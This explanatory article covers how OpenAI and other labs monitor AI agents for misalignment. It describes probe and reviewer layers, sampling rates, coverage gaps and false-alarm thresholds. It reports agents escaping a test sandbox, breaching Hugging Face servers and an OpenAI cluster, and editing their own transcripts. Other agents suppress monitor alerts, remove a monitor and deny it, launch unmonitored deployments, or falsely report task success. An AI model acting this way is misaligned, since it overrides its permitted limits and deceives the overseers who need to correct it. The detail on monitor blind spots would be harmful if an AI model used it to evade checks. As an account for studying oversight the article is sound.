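Suppose an agent sends a request to an outside server from a test environment that should have no internet access. Activation probes, which OpenAI calls Layer 0, score the agent's activations as it works. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, reports that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many problems as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. Anything they flag goes to the next layer, along with a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says OpenAI takes this sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

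The sample is more likely to catch a recurring problem than a single disaster. If the probes miss a kind of misbehaviour entirely, the sample has a 5% chance of including it if it happens once, and a 64% chance of including at least one instance if it happens 20 times.

Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. In the example, the reasoning might show that the agent was trying to install a missing software package, or that it knew the request broke the rules.

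If the reviewer flags something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what the evaluation was meant to allow, and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need a response, such as an escape from a test environment, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

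Layer 3 covers sensitive work, such as training runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It compares the transcript with network logs, system records and past incidents. If the agent wrote that its request had failed but the network log shows data coming back, the investigator has evidence that the transcript alone could not provide. Urgent alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

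Alerts don't affect the training reward, which avoids giving the model an incentive to hide what the monitors look for. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company uses trends in these alerts to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. Those decisions still create some selection pressure for models that trigger fewer alerts.

### Where OpenAI skips the probes

Traffic from frontier models' reinforcement learning runs and from internal Codex use bypasses the probes and goes straight to the language-model reviewer. NDTV Profit gives the sensitivity of the probes as the reason. This could mean that probes tuned to catch nearly everything flag so much of this traffic that filtering it saves little, or that OpenAI doesn't trust them where a miss would be most serious. This traffic is monitored more closely as a result, because the reviewer checks all of it instead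 of a selection.

It also means that OpenAI relies mainly on written reasoning and actions to monitor agents in some of its most sensitive work, although GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become less informative. Even where the probes run, they may not make up for that loss of information. If a probe flags an agent whose reasoning and actions look innocent, the reviewer could dismiss the alarm unless it also receives the probe's score and gives that score some weight.

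Reading everything takes a lot of compute. In August 2026, before OpenAI described the current system, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI's monitoring used about a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Probes can reduce the compute needed only for traffic that passes through them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on an internal research model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them off the internet. They coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials for the platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on these evaluations.

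*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. The agents had believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and had looked into ways of changing them. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

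Henry notes that the word "activation" appears nowhere in METR's 91-page report. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry takes this as an argument for reading what models compute as well as what they write. A probe running during the incident might have left a record that didn't depend on the agents' own account. A probe applied afterwards would have been less useful, because activations are lost unless someone saves them, and recomputing them takes both the model and the original text. If an agent has altered the transcript, the recomputed activations will reflect the altered version. Network logs are a more direct check, because they record what an agent's machine sent and received regardless of what is in the transcript.

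OpenAI has since replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also studied the incident closely before the replay, so the result is better evidence that the stack would catch a repeat than that it would catch something new.

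The replay also can't show how much the probes contributed. OpenAI claimed in its original report on the incident, which Henry quotes, that the CoT monitoring system it used elsewhere would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, the main failure was that nobody had turned a monitor on.

A 30-hour warning is useful only if someone receives it. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach people only during office hours, and that OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. If agents escaped from an evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the system didn't pause the work automatically, staff might not see the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

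A case from September is stronger evidence, because the monitors were running on a live training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model used a fault in the network configuration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. If such runs already bypassed the probes in September, the layers that read text and logs must have detected the incident. A single success is also not enough to estimate what share of such incidents the stack catches.

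### Work that no monitor sees

A monitor's recall applies only to the traffic it receives. If a monitor receives 90% of the traffic and catches 80% of the harmful steps in it, it catches 72% overall, and less if misbehaviour is more common in the traffic it doesn't receive.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools. Such claims need outside checks. In March, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood tested an earlier version of the stack in July and August and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered might have gone unreviewed between May and July.

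Agents can also create gaps in monitoring during ordinary work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post anything in Slack while it collected feedback there. The agent took this rule to cover the monitor's alerts too and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. In the other case, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitor while copying part of a software system, then denied it when the user asked.

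Both agents had considered whether the monitor should stay on, so a CoT monitor had evidence to find. A lie detector like Hollinsworth and colleagues' might have caught Astra's denial if Astra knew it was false. It probably wouldn't have flagged the statement about Slack, which was misleading but true. OpenAI's system didn't automatically stop either run, and neither case received the severity rating that immediately pages the security team.

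OpenAI has also seen several cases of an agent launching a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitors still covered the agent, but not the new deployment. The company has since instructed an automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement. It can't yet explain why the agents behaved as they did, and plans to probe their activations, among other methods, to find out.

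### Turning scores into alarms over a long task

False alarms add up over repeated checks, but how fast depends on whether the checks go wrong on the same tasks. With ten checks per task and a 5% false-positive rate per check, Gao's formulas imply that 40% of harmless tasks will trigger a false alarm if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the share could be anywhere from 5%, if all ten checks go wrong on the same tasks, to 50%, if no two checks go wrong on the same task. A developer therefore can't use the per-check error rate alone to work out how many harmless tasks will trigger an alarm.

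Gao sets the threshold using whole tasks. The developer runs the monitor on a set of harmless tasks and records the highest score in each. With 59 tasks, the minimum for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the threshold has to be the highest recorded score. With 93 tasks, the second-highest is enough, so one unusual task no longer determines the threshold.

A large company needs a far lower false-positive rate. Suppose its agents complete 50,000 harmless tasks a day and its staff can investigate 50 false alarms. At most 0.1% of harmless tasks can then raise an alarm, and showing with 95% confidence that a monitoring system meets this limit takes at least 2,995 harmless tasks. If each task has 20 independent checks, each check can have a false-positive rate of only about 0.005%. This is a practical reason to have AI agents investigate initial alarms before a person does.

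Some monitors have no usable threshold when false alarms must be rare. In Gao's test with planted instructions, one activation probe had an AUROC of 92%, but with a threshold intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed those instructions. A few harmless runs with very high scores can push the threshold above every bad run, even if most bad runs outscore most harmless ones. Testing more harmless tasks gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't separate overlapping scores or help if the agents later do a different kind of work.

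An acceptable average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If 90% of harmless tasks are ordinary programming with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 10% are security testing with a rate of 41%, the overall rate is 5%. Gao suggests a developer could instead apply the false-alarm limit to each group separately, which requires enough test cases in each.

Waiting for a second flag reduces false alarms but delays the response. In the earlier example of 20 independent checks with a 1% false-positive rate, requiring two flags in a row cuts the share of harmless tasks that raise an alarm from 18% to about 0.2%. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless work that looks suspicious at one check is likely to look suspicious at the next. Waiting might also miss an agent that misbehaves too briefly to trigger a second flag.

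The interval between checks also affects how quickly people learn of misbehaviour. For frontier training and internal Codex use, OpenAI runs its reviewer at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space. The company is moving towards intervals of at most 30 minutes. Misbehaviour that starts just after a check could then continue for 30 minutes before the next one, and an urgent alert could take another 15 minutes to reach a person.

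### Asking the agent to check its own claims

A monitor can also send its alarm back to the agent. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to detect when an agent is likely to report success on a task it hasn't completed as required. For example, an agent might fail to open a file, guess its contents, and present the guess as if it came from the file. If the agent admits it guessed, its report counts as faithful.

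Xu and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A missing file or broken tool made some of the tasks impossible to complete as asked. Of the 3,210 runs they collected, 940 ended in an unfaithful report.

At each step, the probe reads the activation at the last token of the agent's input, before the agent writes anything new. It joins this vector with the one from the first step, which represents the original task, and a weighted average of those from recent steps. If the average covers three steps, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, from oldest to most recent. The probe then applies a linear function to the combined vector to produce a risk score.

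If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system interrupts the task and asks the agent to review its history and check whether it has evidence for its progress, whether a tool or file failed, and whether it needs to disclose a substitute source. The system repeats this until the score falls or the agent reaches a limit on attempts, and runs a similar check before the final report. On average, the probe's AUROC was 8.6 percentage points higher than that of the best language-model judge, and the corrections reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6%.

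The probe may have gained some accuracy by recognising where a task came from. Only the impossible tasks could produce unfaithful reports, and those tasks came from earlier research, while GPT-5.5 generated the tasks that agents could complete. Recognising the source wouldn't help the probe distinguish unfaithful reports from honest admissions of failure, though, because both came from the impossible tasks.

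The correction loop also creates, within a single task, the same problem as training against a monitor. The loop stops when the probe's score falls, but the score could fall because the agent has become more honest or because its new text no longer triggers the probe. To tell which, a developer would need to check the final reports against what the agents did, without using the probe. The method also seems better suited to agents that cut corners or lose track than to agents that deceive on purpose, since a deceptive agent learns from the prompt that something has been flagged.

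### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic relies more on reviewing transcripts after the fact, according to Diario TI's summary of the company's August 2026 risk report. Its monitors are weaker than the models they monitor. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The company says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but gives no percentages.

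Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models accessed real systems without permission. Sampling at that rate might reveal a common problem, but it would almost certainly miss a handful of serious incidents.

Outside testers found weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic that could let an agent avoid review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses in its own system. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards.

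Google DeepMind has also described how it supervises its internal agents. Diario TI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use several layers of monitoring and depend on reading the models' reasoning, which the companies consider fragile evidence. It mentions outside reviews only for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's stack is the clearest public example of using probes to screen agents for misalignment.

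The differences between these disclosures make the systems hard to compare. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company and test specific claims about its monitoring. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the proposal, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. The claims to test include that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect a model operating inside the company without authorisation, and that they are themselves trustworthy. OpenAI's replay provides evidence about detection, but only for one known incident. Showing that monitors are trustworthy requires separate evidence, because companies often build them from their own models.

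The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (December 2026) gives more general guidance. Its definition of monitorability covers any available evidence, so it can include both activations and network logs. AISI advises that monitoring should be able to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, and that it should catch honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. It also warns that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task, and that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

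### Who can run such a stack?

A developer has access to the model's activations and chain of thought, as well as the records of its own computers, so it can run every layer of the monitoring stack. It can also save probe scores while the model works, so it doesn't have to reconstruct activations after an incident.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has the same kinds of access. Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that a research group can build a working probe and correction loop for a small model. But few users will have enough harmless tasks to establish a very low false-alarm rate, or staff who can respond to alarms at night.

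Customers who use a proprietary model over the internet typically receive neither its activations nor its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives one argument for withholding the reasoning. Reasoning that the model hasn't been trained to keep presentable stays more useful for monitoring but may be unfit to show to users. OpenAI suggested that a separate model could summarise it or clean it up for them.

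These customers depend partly on the developer's own checks. OpenAI has adapted its monitors for some external uses of its most capable models, within technical and privacy limits. Unlike the internal system, these monitors don't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product supports it, they can pause a conversation and show the user what to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

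A customer can still monitor an agent's actions, sometimes better than the developer can. If the agent works on the customer's computers, the customer can compare its final report with file changes, database records and network logs. For example, if the agent reports backing up a database, the customer can check that the backup exists and restores correctly. Such checks can expose a false report without access to the model, but they reveal little about a plan the agent hasn't yet acted on.
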